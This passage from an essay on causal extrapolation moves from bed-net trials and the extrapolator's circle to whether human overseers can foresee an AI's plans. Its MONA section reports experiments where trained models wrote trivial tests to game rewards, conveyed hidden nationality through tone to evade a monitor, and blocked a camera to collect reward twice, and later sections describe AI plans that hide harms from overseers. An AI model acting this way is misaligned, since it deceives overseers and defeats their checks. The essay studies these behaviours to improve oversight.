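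Khosrowi also criticises the methods that economists use to adjust a trial's result for a new population. These methods work like the reweighting by age in the example of the two towns. Let $W$ be a variable that changes the size of the effect. In his simplest model, the effect of one more unit of the treatment is

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X}=b+gW$$

where $g$ says how strongly $W$ changes the effect. Suppose that more schooling raises test scores by more when pupils also get extra lessons, because the lessons help them review the material. In the trial, $b=2$, $g=5$ and a fifth of pupils had extra lessons, so the effect was 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3 points. In the target, three-fifths of pupils have extra lessons, so the adjusted forecast is 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5 points. But if other pupils there mock those who need extra lessons, $g$ might be −2, and the true effect would be 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 points.

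The adjustment is therefore correct only if $g$ is the same in both places. Researchers could check this with an experiment in the target that varied both schooling and extra lessons, but that experiment would also show the effect of schooling there, so they would no longer need the original trial.

This is a good argument against measuring $g$ in the target, but measurement is not the only way to learn that two quantities are equal. Somebody who buys two thermometers from the same batch can expect them to have the same error without knowing how large it is. Similarly, a doctor may have reason to believe that a vitamin has the same effect in two groups of children without knowing what that effect is, because human bodies share so much of their biology. Premise 2 of the circle leaves out this kind of evidence. However, shared origins support some comparisons better than others. Trott accepts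 that researchers may reasonably expect mechanisms preserved by evolution to be similar across species, but doubts that this helps much with the response to a new synthetic drug. Shared ancestry would be even less useful for predicting whether pupils mock each other.

### From a circle to a bind

In later work, Khosrowi (2021), in *What’s (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the problem as a matter of degree. Knowledge of the target may leave the original study with a small part to play instead of none. He calls this broader problem the extrapolator's bind, and builds it into an account of what a successful extrapolation requires:

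1. It answers the question that the forecaster asked about the target.
2. The evidence and background knowledge justify the answer well enough for the decision at hand.
3. The answer turns out to be accurate enough.
4. The original study remains relevant enough to the answer.

A forecaster can test for relevance by imagining that the study had come out differently. Suppose a trial found that nets reduce malaria by 40%, and the ministry forecasts a reduction of 30% in its own region. If the ministry would have forecast 30% even after a trial that found 10%, the trial had no influence on the number. The trial may still have made the ministry more confident, which Khosrowi also counts as relevance. He sees a trade-off between precision and relevance, because a more precise forecast usually needs more evidence from the target, and that evidence can make the original study less relevant.

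He considers selection diagrams especially vulnerable because researchers rarely know enough to draw one, and those who did might often be able to work out the effect from that knowledge alone.

The fourth condition matters more to organisations that pay for trials and collect the results, because they want those results to be useful elsewhere and would be seriously disappointed if they were redundant. A health ministry that has learned enough about its own region to predict the effect of nets without any foreign trial still has its forecast. Khosrowi suggests that where the bind is likely, money might be better spent on theories of how a policy works. For an untried action, there may be no earlier trial to make redundant, and the forecaster's difficulty is whether anyone can learn the parts of the mechanism before taking the action.

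### Two attempts to set the circle aside

Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when a predictive inference from one population to another is good. He adds that some of these inferences are deductive, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He therefore calls Steel's demand for a way out of the circle "misplaced", at least for predictions. Inference with a transport formula is deductive in this sense, since the forecast follows from the diagram and the data by mathematics alone.

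Khosrowi and Marcellesi disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different tasks. Marcellesi is concerned with which premises would justify a prediction, while Khosrowi, who thinks the difficulty is worst for prediction, asks how anyone could come to know those premises. A ministry that wants to hand out nets has to do both, and it can't learn from the validity of an argument whether people will use the nets for fishing.

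Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, thinks that researchers should start with a hypothesis about the population they care about and ask what evidence would support it. Commonly, they instead establish a result in one system and then ask where else it holds. He uses a calculation to show how much this common approach demands. Suppose that the best direct study of the target would give a hypothesis a probability of 0.7, that an experiment on a model, such as a rat, gives the matching claim about the model a probability of $q$, and that the step from model to target is 85% reliable. Using the model is then worthwhile only if $0.85q$ is greater than 0.7, so $q$ has to be above about 0.82.

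Reiss still finds uses for animal experiments. Mice and rats that breathed vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed a very rare cancer of the liver's blood vessels, and doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Because the cancer is so rare, other causes could hardly explain the pattern. The human cases provided the proof, but researchers knew what to look for because of the animal experiments.

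Reiss's advice is sound when people can study the target directly, as they could with vinyl chloride because people had already been exposed to it. If nobody has yet taken an action, there are no cases to examine, so the forecaster can't do the direct study that Reiss compares with the detour. His advice to begin with the target and ask what would have to be true there is still useful, because it leads the forecaster to the individual parts of the mechanism.

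### Which parts can be learned in advance?

Bed nets have one part that researchers can study in advance and one that they mostly cannot. The nets work only if the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes. Khosrowi points out that researchers could catch mosquitoes in the second region and test the insecticide on them. This is cheap and safe, and it doesn't require handing out nets. The test does not show how much malaria would fall, so the trial in the first region is still needed. The circle fails here because premise 3 is false of a single part. Researchers can know that the insecticide works on these mosquitoes without knowing the programme's effect. Tests of aflatoxin on human cells had the same advantage.

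People also have to hang up the nets. Somebody has to give them nets to observe whether they will, and then the ministry is learning the programme's effect by running it, so the circle holds for this part. The best alternative is to ask people what they would do. Khosrowi thinks that villagers who would rather fish with a net could often say so, and that people with local knowledge could warn of customs that might interfere. This would not reveal the programme's whole effect, because villagers can't report how much malaria the nets would prevent. But people may overestimate their own diligence, or say whatever they think will get them a free net. Nobody can report some effects in advance, such as how much better a child would do at school after treatment for worms.

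If the action is harmless on a small scale, the ministry can give nets to one village and watch. This does not refute the circle, since the ministry still has to act to learn the effect, but it makes acting first acceptable. A small trial can mislead, however, when the action would change the system around it. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners came to prefer renting machines to hiring their neighbours. Poor villagers lost wages, and the landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had once secured workers for the next harvest. A trial on a few fields would probably have shown that the second crop grew well but missed the loss of wages, because most landowners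 would still have needed their neighbours.

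## Can human overseers supply the structure for an AI's unfamiliar strategies?

A health ministry that hands out bed nets at least knows how a net works, but overseers may not know how an AI system's proposed plan works, because the system may have searched through far more possibilities than people could. If a small trial would be too dangerous, the overseers face the extrapolator's circle for any part of the plan that they can study only by carrying it out.

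### Five things to supply

Imagine a hospital where an AI system manages appointments and a manager has to approve each change it proposes. To predict the effect of a change by the methods described so far, the manager needs five kinds of knowledge:

| What the manager supplies | What it says | Where it might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | What the change affects that matters for the outcome | Experience of running the hospital |
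| Arrows | Which variables affect which | Experience, research, past trials |
| Absent arrows | Which variables do not affect which | An argument that no other route exists |
| Functional forms | How much each variable responds, including at levels that nobody has seen | Theory, or experiments on single parts |
| Inputs | The value to which the change sets each variable it touches | The plan itself, or a small pilot |

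How much of this the manager could supply depends on what is new in the proposal. Suppose the system proposes using text reminders in the children's clinic after they have worked for adults. The action is known and only the setting is new, so the manager can probably supply nearly everything. Staff know that parents read the messages, and that separated parents may each assume the other is bringing the child. Records show how many families have given a mobile number. The manager still has to judge whether parents respond to a reminder about a child as they would to one about themselves, but people who work with families have some basis for judging that.

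Suppose the hospital has 100 appointment slots a day and normally books 100 patients, of whom 75 come. On some days it has booked 120 patients, and 90 came. On other days it booked 100 and phoned them all, and 90 came. The system now proposes booking 120 patients and phoning them all, which would bring in 120 × 0.9 = 108 patients if the calls work as well as before. No day in the log had more than 90 patients, so a curve fitted to the log would not show that problems start above 100. The manager sees at once that 108 is too many because she knows how many patients the doctors can see. She would find it harder to predict how many of the patients they turned away would come back.

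Overseers will find it harder to supply the structure for a proposal that works through a new mechanism. Suppose the system wants to launch an app that lets patients swap appointments. The manager can see how this might raise attendance, since patients who can't come would pass their slot to somebody who can. She may not foresee that some patients will book early slots they don't need, to have something to swap, and that sicker people with nothing to offer will wait longer. Nobody at the hospital has had a reason to think about this, because patients could not trade appointments before. An economist who studies markets might spot the problem, but the manager would have to know to ask one.

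### Denying side effects that nobody has thought of

The manager's mistake about the app was an omission. Anyone who leaves an arrow out of a causal diagram is ruling out a side effect, and people rule out many more than they notice. With ten variables in a fixed causal order, one of them the proposed change, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible arrows, so a manager who draws 12 has ruled out the other 33.

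The manager can use records to test many of her denials about other variables, because a missing arrow often implies that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed. Nobody has tried the proposed change, so she has no records to test her denials about it. Nine of the 45 possible arrows start at the change. If she draws two of them, her denials of the other seven rest on her judgement alone. If each denial has a 95% chance of being right and her mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven are right is $0.95^7$, or about 70%.

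Even that is optimistic, because it counts only the variables she thought to include. Going through every pair would not have revealed the problem with the app if no variable described why people book appointments.

Drawing a causal arrow is easier to justify than leaving one out, because it requires knowing only one route from cause to effect, while leaving one out requires considering every possible route. The doctors who gave heart patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats were right about the route they knew, but the drugs killed people through a different route.

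### Training an AI to do what its overseer can foresee

Another approach is to keep an AI from learning plans that its overseer cannot follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this in reinforcement learning, where an AI tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. An AI can earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want, which is called reward hacking. The method is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

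MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest reward now plus expected rewards later, while MONA counts only the reward now and the overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_t,a_t)+E\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number that reduces the weight of distant rewards. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

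Suppose an AI first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.9, because both are correct. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the AI learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train that step. This is 0.9 for either kind of test, so the AI gains nothing by making its later work easier. If the overseer gives slightly more approval to thorough tests, the AI learns to write those.

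Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Ordinary training led the model to write simple tests and earn high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured rewards were lower.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English woman than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised these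 rewrites, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. Under MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no real difference to the model's decisions.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. The agent could earn the reward twice if it first used a block to obstruct the camera watching the hole. Agents that planned far ahead obstructed the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, agents at some planning distances got good results without cheating.

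In all of these experiments, the approval came from language models with narrow instructions or from a calculation based on the behaviour the researchers wanted, never from a human overseer's forecast. The results therefore show that MONA can remove the incentive for multi-step cheating when the approval is roughly right, but not that people could give such approval for a complicated plan.

An overseer with poor foresight also cannot safely rely on observed outcomes instead. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan experiment in which approval for a rewritten application depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model again learned to reveal nationality through tone, because doing so improved the decision. Approval therefore has to rest on the overseer's own understanding of why a step should help, which is structural knowledge.

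Overseers can borrow some of this knowledge, for instance by commissioning a research team or opening a market in which people bet on the result. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan application might correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer that anything was wrong.

The drawback of MONA is that an AI cannot easily learn a good strategy that its overseer would not recognise as good. When the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, its 37th move in the second game at first looked like a blunder to experts. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this restriction would have no benefit, because the rules determine exactly who has won. In a hospital, a baffling plan might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in how the hospital measures success, and overseers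 cannot reliably tell which.

MONA also does not protect against a single step that looks good but is bad, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose reward hacks people would miss. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could probably still detect and correct.

### How well do people forecast untested treatments?

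Several studies have measured people's foresight by asking them to predict the results of experiments. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes that encouraged members of an American gym chain to exercise, using messages and small rewards. The study had 61,293 participants. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best one rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

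The judges also greatly overestimated the programmes' effects. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalysed the forecasts of 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies. They expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. Members without a programme went about 1.5 times a week, so the practitioners expected attendance to more than double. Forecasting no effect for every programme would have given an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 6.02 for the practitioners.

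The forecasters' failure to pick the best programmes is weaker evidence than it looks. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each forecaster saw only three programmes and that each programme got about five forecasts from practitioners. Most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, so the experiment could not reliably rank them. A later trial of 22 text messages about flu vaccination was a fairer test because forecasters made predictions about every message. Laypeople missed the best message, but their predictions correlated with the results at 0.6. The predictions of scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results.

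Experience may improve forecasts a little. Bowen also looked at how 237 behavioural scientists forecast the results of trials run by two American government advisory units. The average trial raised the desired behaviour by 1.6 percentage points, but the scientists expected 5.0. Those who had run more than five such trials overestimated by 2.2 points, and those who had run none by about 3.6, though this difference could be due to chance.

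Another of Bowen's cases concerns new amounts and forms of a familiar incentive. Researchers told 213 economists how hard people worked at a dull typing task for no pay, for 1 cent per 100 points and for 10 cents per 100 points. The economists then predicted effort under 15 other conditions, such as delayed payment or payment to a charity. Bowen joined the three known results with straight lines and predicted the rest from the size of the payment alone. His predictions were about as accurate as the economists' if he assumed people care nothing for the charity, and somewhat more accurate than theirs if he assumed people care about it as much as about their own pay, though again the difference could be chance.

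The economists predicted the direction of most effects correctly but overestimated their size. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce the average score by 71 points, but it fell by 25, from 2,029 to 2,004. Bowen suggests that people who are asked about a treatment concentrate on it and forget everything else that influences behaviour. An overseer with the same habit would overestimate a plan's intended effect and could easily miss its side effects.

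### How well do people forecast research ideas?

Experts in a technical field do not clearly do better, at least when they judge an idea from its description. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle text. Each received a research idea at random, either from a human expert or from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent about 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the finished projects. Si and colleagues compared these ratings with ones that other experts had given the same ideas beforehand, on a scale from 1 to 10:

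| | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On average, experts had judged the effectiveness of human ideas about accurately but overrated that of AI ideas by nearly two points. The difference between the two groups' final ratings could be due to chance, but the difference in how far their ratings fell is too large for that. Reviewers judged that the researchers had carried out both kinds of idea equally faithfully. In most cases, ratings of individual ideas before they were carried out correlated only weakly with ratings afterward.

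The AI system is now old, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who were worse at judging ideas from an unfamiliar kind of author. Reviewers who could see experiments noticed weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had overlooked.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters the simpler task of saying which of two ideas for reaching the same goal had done better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached 60.0%. The specialists often chose the worse idea because its mathematics impressed them.

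Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, only seven pairs more than the specialists' majority vote, so the size of its lead is uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, its accuracy was 77%, while untrained models did about as well as chance. It was also right on 63.6% of comparisons between unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues.

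Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained similar results with a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of research methods. After training, the small model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. The main test was easier than a real forecast because its ideas came from the same years and rankings as the training data. They report that the model's skill partly carried over to newer ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis.

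An overseer could use such a model to decide which proposals deserve a closer look, but the model would not supply the missing structure. The most accurate versions give an answer without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained their model on its own written reasoning, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues' model lost about six percentage points of accuracy when it had to explain its answers. These models also learned from thousands of ideas that people had already tried. Wen and colleagues' system breaks a new idea into components and looks for papers about each one, so it would have less relevant information if an idea used a mechanism that no paper had described.

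### Plans made only of understood parts

The forecasters in these studies mostly had to judge a whole treatment or idea at once. Engineers and clinicians often do better by working from the parts. An engineer can calculate the forces on a bridge of a new design because beams have known strengths and forces combine by known laws. An anaesthetist can choose a drug mixture she has never used before if she knows how each drug acts and which ones interact. McFadden also worked from parts to make his accurate forecast for the San Francisco trains.

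An overseer could therefore require an AI to build its plans only from parts that people understand. The hospital's system might be allowed to choose among letters, calls and texts and to vary the number of bookings within tested limits, but not to launch an app. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for data centres, where engineers set safe limits and an AI chooses freely within them.

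This makes the manager's task much easier, because she already knows the variables and roughly how each part behaves, and the plan specifies how it will set the inputs. She still has to judge how the parts affect one another. That judgment can go wrong, as it would on the day when 108 patients came for 100 slots. As with pairs of genes, adding up the separate effects can give the right answer most of the time and still fail in every case where the combined effect is unexpected.

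A plan can also be harmful even though each part is familiar. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that has to make money using a computer and learns to send people malicious emails that lock their files until they pay. Overseers understand what it means to open an email account, write a message or attach a file, but they also have to understand what these actions do together. In this example they would, but the purpose of a plan with thousands of steps might be much harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues think that restricting an AI to low-risk actions works mainly where people know which actions are risky and where there are few ways to reach any given result. An AI that runs a hospital's booking system might meet these conditions, but one with general access to the internet would not.

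### When the AI knows mechanisms that its overseers do not

A rule that allows only understood parts would also exclude some of the strategies that make a capable AI most worth consulting. If the AI discovered a new way to prevent infections, the hospital's doctors could not use it until they had learned how it works or tested it. They could test a treatment in a trial, but if a plan could do irreversible harm at the first attempt, they would have to understand the AI's argument for it first.

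Human overseers may be unable to supply this structure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that when AI systems research how to make more powerful AI safe, a correct solution might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on rules of thumb that an AI has drawn from patterns in enormous amounts of data. In either case, an overseer could not name the variables needed to draw the causal diagram.

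Reviewers would also find mistakes harder to catch. An AI may make errors that would not occur to a person, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test to the AI being tested. Training makes this worse if it rewards work that people approve of, because the mistakes that survive are the ones people don't notice.

The same selection affects the arrows a manager leaves out. Suppose an AI considers 100 plans, and ten of them save money by causing a harm that the manager cannot see. If she chose a plan at random, she would get a harmful one 10% of the time. But if the AI proposes the plan that looks best to her, and the hidden saving makes those ten look better than all the others, she gets a harmful one every time. The 95% figure for each denial would then be far too high, even if she is right about 95% of the side effects she rules out in ordinary work.

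It might help to divide a plan into smaller questions and give each to a different expert. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this is useful when the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but some will still require difficult judgements. The experts may also share a mistake. If ten doctors who trained at the same hospital all say that a plan has no side effects, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In most of science, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often reviewers would be fooled, so their case is strongest as a reason not to treat reviewers' approval as proof that a plan is safe.

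Overseers may also lose knowledge they now have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who supervise automated systems for long periods become less vigilant and lose practice in the underlying work. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers often treat an AI's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Some of this evidence is preliminary or self-reported, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same pattern in industrial automation in 1983. Staff at the imaginary hospital had learned from years of phoning families about missed appointments that separated parents might each expect the other to bring the child. Once the AI makes those calls, new staff will have fewer chances to learn this.

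## Could the AI supply the causal model, and could people check it?

An AI that has run a hospital's bookings for years may have learned things about patients that the staff no longer get a chance to learn. Its overseers might ask it for a causal model instead of drawing one themselves. This would help only if the AI has such a model and the overseers can check it.

### Why a capable agent must contain a model

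Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict what its actions do. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with some probability $p$. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. They assume that the probabilities never change, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the whole state.

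The agent must also be competent. It has to handle goals with up to $n$ stages, including goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can see which actions the agent picks for different goals can then compute an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

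The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which one it can reach more reliably. For example, suppose an agent is about to phone ten similar patients and can bet on how many will attend. Given a choice between "at least eight" and "seven or fewer", it bets on at least eight. Given a choice between "eight or fewer" and "nine or more", it bets on eight or fewer. If it always takes the better bet, each patient's chance of attending must be between about 74% and 84%. More calls would narrow the range.

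For a true probability of 0.8 and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 stages, and at most 0.06 if it can handle 101. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

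The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With 101 stages and the same $\delta$, the error for an event with a 1% probability could be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Many serious hospital accidents are rarer than that.

The guarantee does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can infer nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. An overseer therefore could not rely on the theorem for an AI trained with a method like MONA, which rewards each step separately.

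The recovered model also lacks some of the arrows in a causal diagram. Suppose waiting times and complaints at the hospital rise and fall together on the same day. The agent can predict both after each of its actions without knowing whether long waits cause complaints or dealing with complaints slows the staff down. A manager who wants to shorten waits by a method outside the agent's control needs to know which it is. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent must learn a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in its environment, but adapting to those changes is a more demanding kind of competence.

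Real overseers would face two further difficulties. The theorem requires an AI that sees every state completely, but a hospital described by only 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, and no AI there sees them all completely. The overseers also have to describe the goals they offer the AI, so they cannot ask about a concept that the AI relies on but people don't have.

### Predicting the AI after something changes

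A record of the AI's choices in one environment may not show what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can infer about its behaviour in the new one if the AI acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The records show that 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover on treatment 1, and half recover on treatment 0. Every patient now starts taking another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, and the observer wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer.

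The records don't show how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure had changed. Under the AI's model, total recovery could be anywhere from 40% to 100% on treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% on treatment 0. Let $P_d(z,y)$ be the probability, on treatment $d$, that a patient has healthy blood pressure $z$ and outcome $y$, where 1 means recovery. The smallest advantage that the AI could expect from treatment 1 is

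$$P_1(z,1)+P_0(z,0)-1=0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$$

and the largest is 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that match the records exactly. In one, the new drug leads to 80% recovery on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

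Park and Lee's ranges for experiments in a new setting have the same form, and their width again depends on overlap. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same way, treatment 1 would have an advantage of at least 35 points, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose it.

Weaker assumptions about the AI widen the range. In the original example, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's model matches the records only approximately, and to −0.64 if the AI pursues something merely correlated with recovery. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out nothing if the AI learns that a mechanism has changed but not how. Records from several environments narrow the range, as does knowing where there are no hidden causes. An overseer who wants to predict the AI therefore also needs structural knowledge about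 the model the AI acts on.

### Asking a language model for a diagram

People can ask a language model for the causal diagram. Researchers usually score its answer against a published diagram. Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct arrows that the model draws. The F1 score combines the two. It is 1 for a perfect diagram and close to 0 if either share is very low.

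Language models may have memorised well-known causal diagrams, so high scores on those diagrams can be misleading. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that models such as GPT-4 could reproduce every arrow of Asia, a small medical diagram that researchers have used for decades, from the names of its variables. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a smaller and newer model, did almost as well from the diagram's name alone but showed little or no memory of four other diagrams.

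For a fairer test, Srivastava and colleagues used four diagrams from scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. A leading method of questioning the model had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, but only about 0.55 on an Alzheimer's disease diagram of similar size and 0.05 on a 63-variable diagram of COVID-19 complications. The Alzheimer's comparison is somewhat harsh, because the five experts behind that diagram disagreed considerably and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported.

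Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, built new causal diagrams by fitting real causal relations into random shapes. Without any data, a language model scored 0.63 on diagrams with five variables, 0.44 with ten and 0.36 with 15. These scores may be too high, because the model was given descriptions of the variables written by another language model that had seen the true diagram.

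The most common mistake is drawing too many arrows. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o drew nearly all the correct arrows in two small, well-known diagrams, but between 31% and 77% of the arrows they drew were wrong. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, on every pair of variables in six published diagrams. The models labelled 40.0% of indirect causes as direct, and accepted 36.0% of reversed arrows and 28.2% of other arrows absent from the diagrams. Their stated confidence was at least 80% in over four-fifths of the errors on indirect causes and reversed arrows.

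Extra arrows are usually less dangerous than missing ones, but the models also missed many real arrows. On the five diagrams other than Asia, the larger models found only 48% to 60% of the correct arrows on average. These models are much weaker than the best of 2026, though size alone did not help with the largest diagram, which had 186 variables.

An AI cannot recall a mechanism that nobody has described. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems whose variables had random names. Each model could request observations and experiments within a budget, and then had to identify the direct causes of an outcome. In a separate comparison, the researchers supplied the experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments varied one candidate cause and held the others fixed, but in only nine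 when the other variables were free to respond.

The models were much worse at choosing experiments. Even when the researchers showed Sonnet 4.6 the true diagram and asked only for the effect sizes, it ran no controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts. Across all the models, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of mistakes to drawing conclusions before gathering adequate evidence. An overseer who receives a diagram from an AI would therefore benefit from asking which experiment, if any, supports each arrow.

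### Should a language model decide anything?

Researchers disagree about how much influence a language model should have on a causal diagram. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, would let it guide a search through possible diagrams, but would use only data and statistical methods to decide whether an arrow exists and which way it points.

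One of their arguments is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. This is not very convincing, because how a language model produces text doesn't limit what it may have learned about the world. They make a better, practical argument that a wrong suggestion can mislead a statistical method that would otherwise have worked. They also show that prompts containing part of the answer can inflate a method's score, which they think helps explain the favourable results in other papers.

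*Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) imposes a similar restriction. The language model decides how much weight each statistical method should get, but it cannot add, remove or reverse an arrow.

Others let the language model contribute directly to the causal diagram. Srivastava and colleagues report F1 scores on the Alzheimer's diagram of 0.51 for a standard statistical method, 0.56 for the language model and 0.66 for the two combined. Li and Russo more cautiously query gemini-2.5-flash or gpt-5-mini five times and keep only the unanimous answers. These answers can set the direction of a link that the data support, but they are not allowed to add one. With gemini-2.5-flash, this raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81 on diagrams with five variables, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on diagrams with 15. When the model's suggestions were poor and the statistical evidence was good, accuracy fell by 0.12 on average.

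Memorisation could still account for some of these gains. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) combines a language model's judgements with data and finds that the benefit was no greater for diagrams the model could recognise. But a language model produced the recognition scores, and the paper describes this check as inconclusive.

The favourable results depend on data that can correct the language model. If nobody has tried an action, there are no such data for the arrows that start at it, and the forecaster has to rely on the language model alone. The model is especially unreliable about which arrows are absent. When experts listed impossible arrows for a diagram of Swedish bus delays, the F1 score of Srivastava and colleagues' combined method rose from 0.67 to 0.70. When the researchers instead treated arrows that the language model had not drawn as impossible, F1 on the Alzheimer's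 diagram fell from 0.62 to 0.54 as they ruled out more of them. An overseer should not conclude that a plan has no side effect just because a language model did not mention one.

### Two proposals that rely on such models

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Before an AI acts, a separate check would have to show that the action meets a safety requirement according to a model of the world. The guarantee is only as good as that model, so they rank world models by how people build and audit them. One option is a causal model that human experts have audited.

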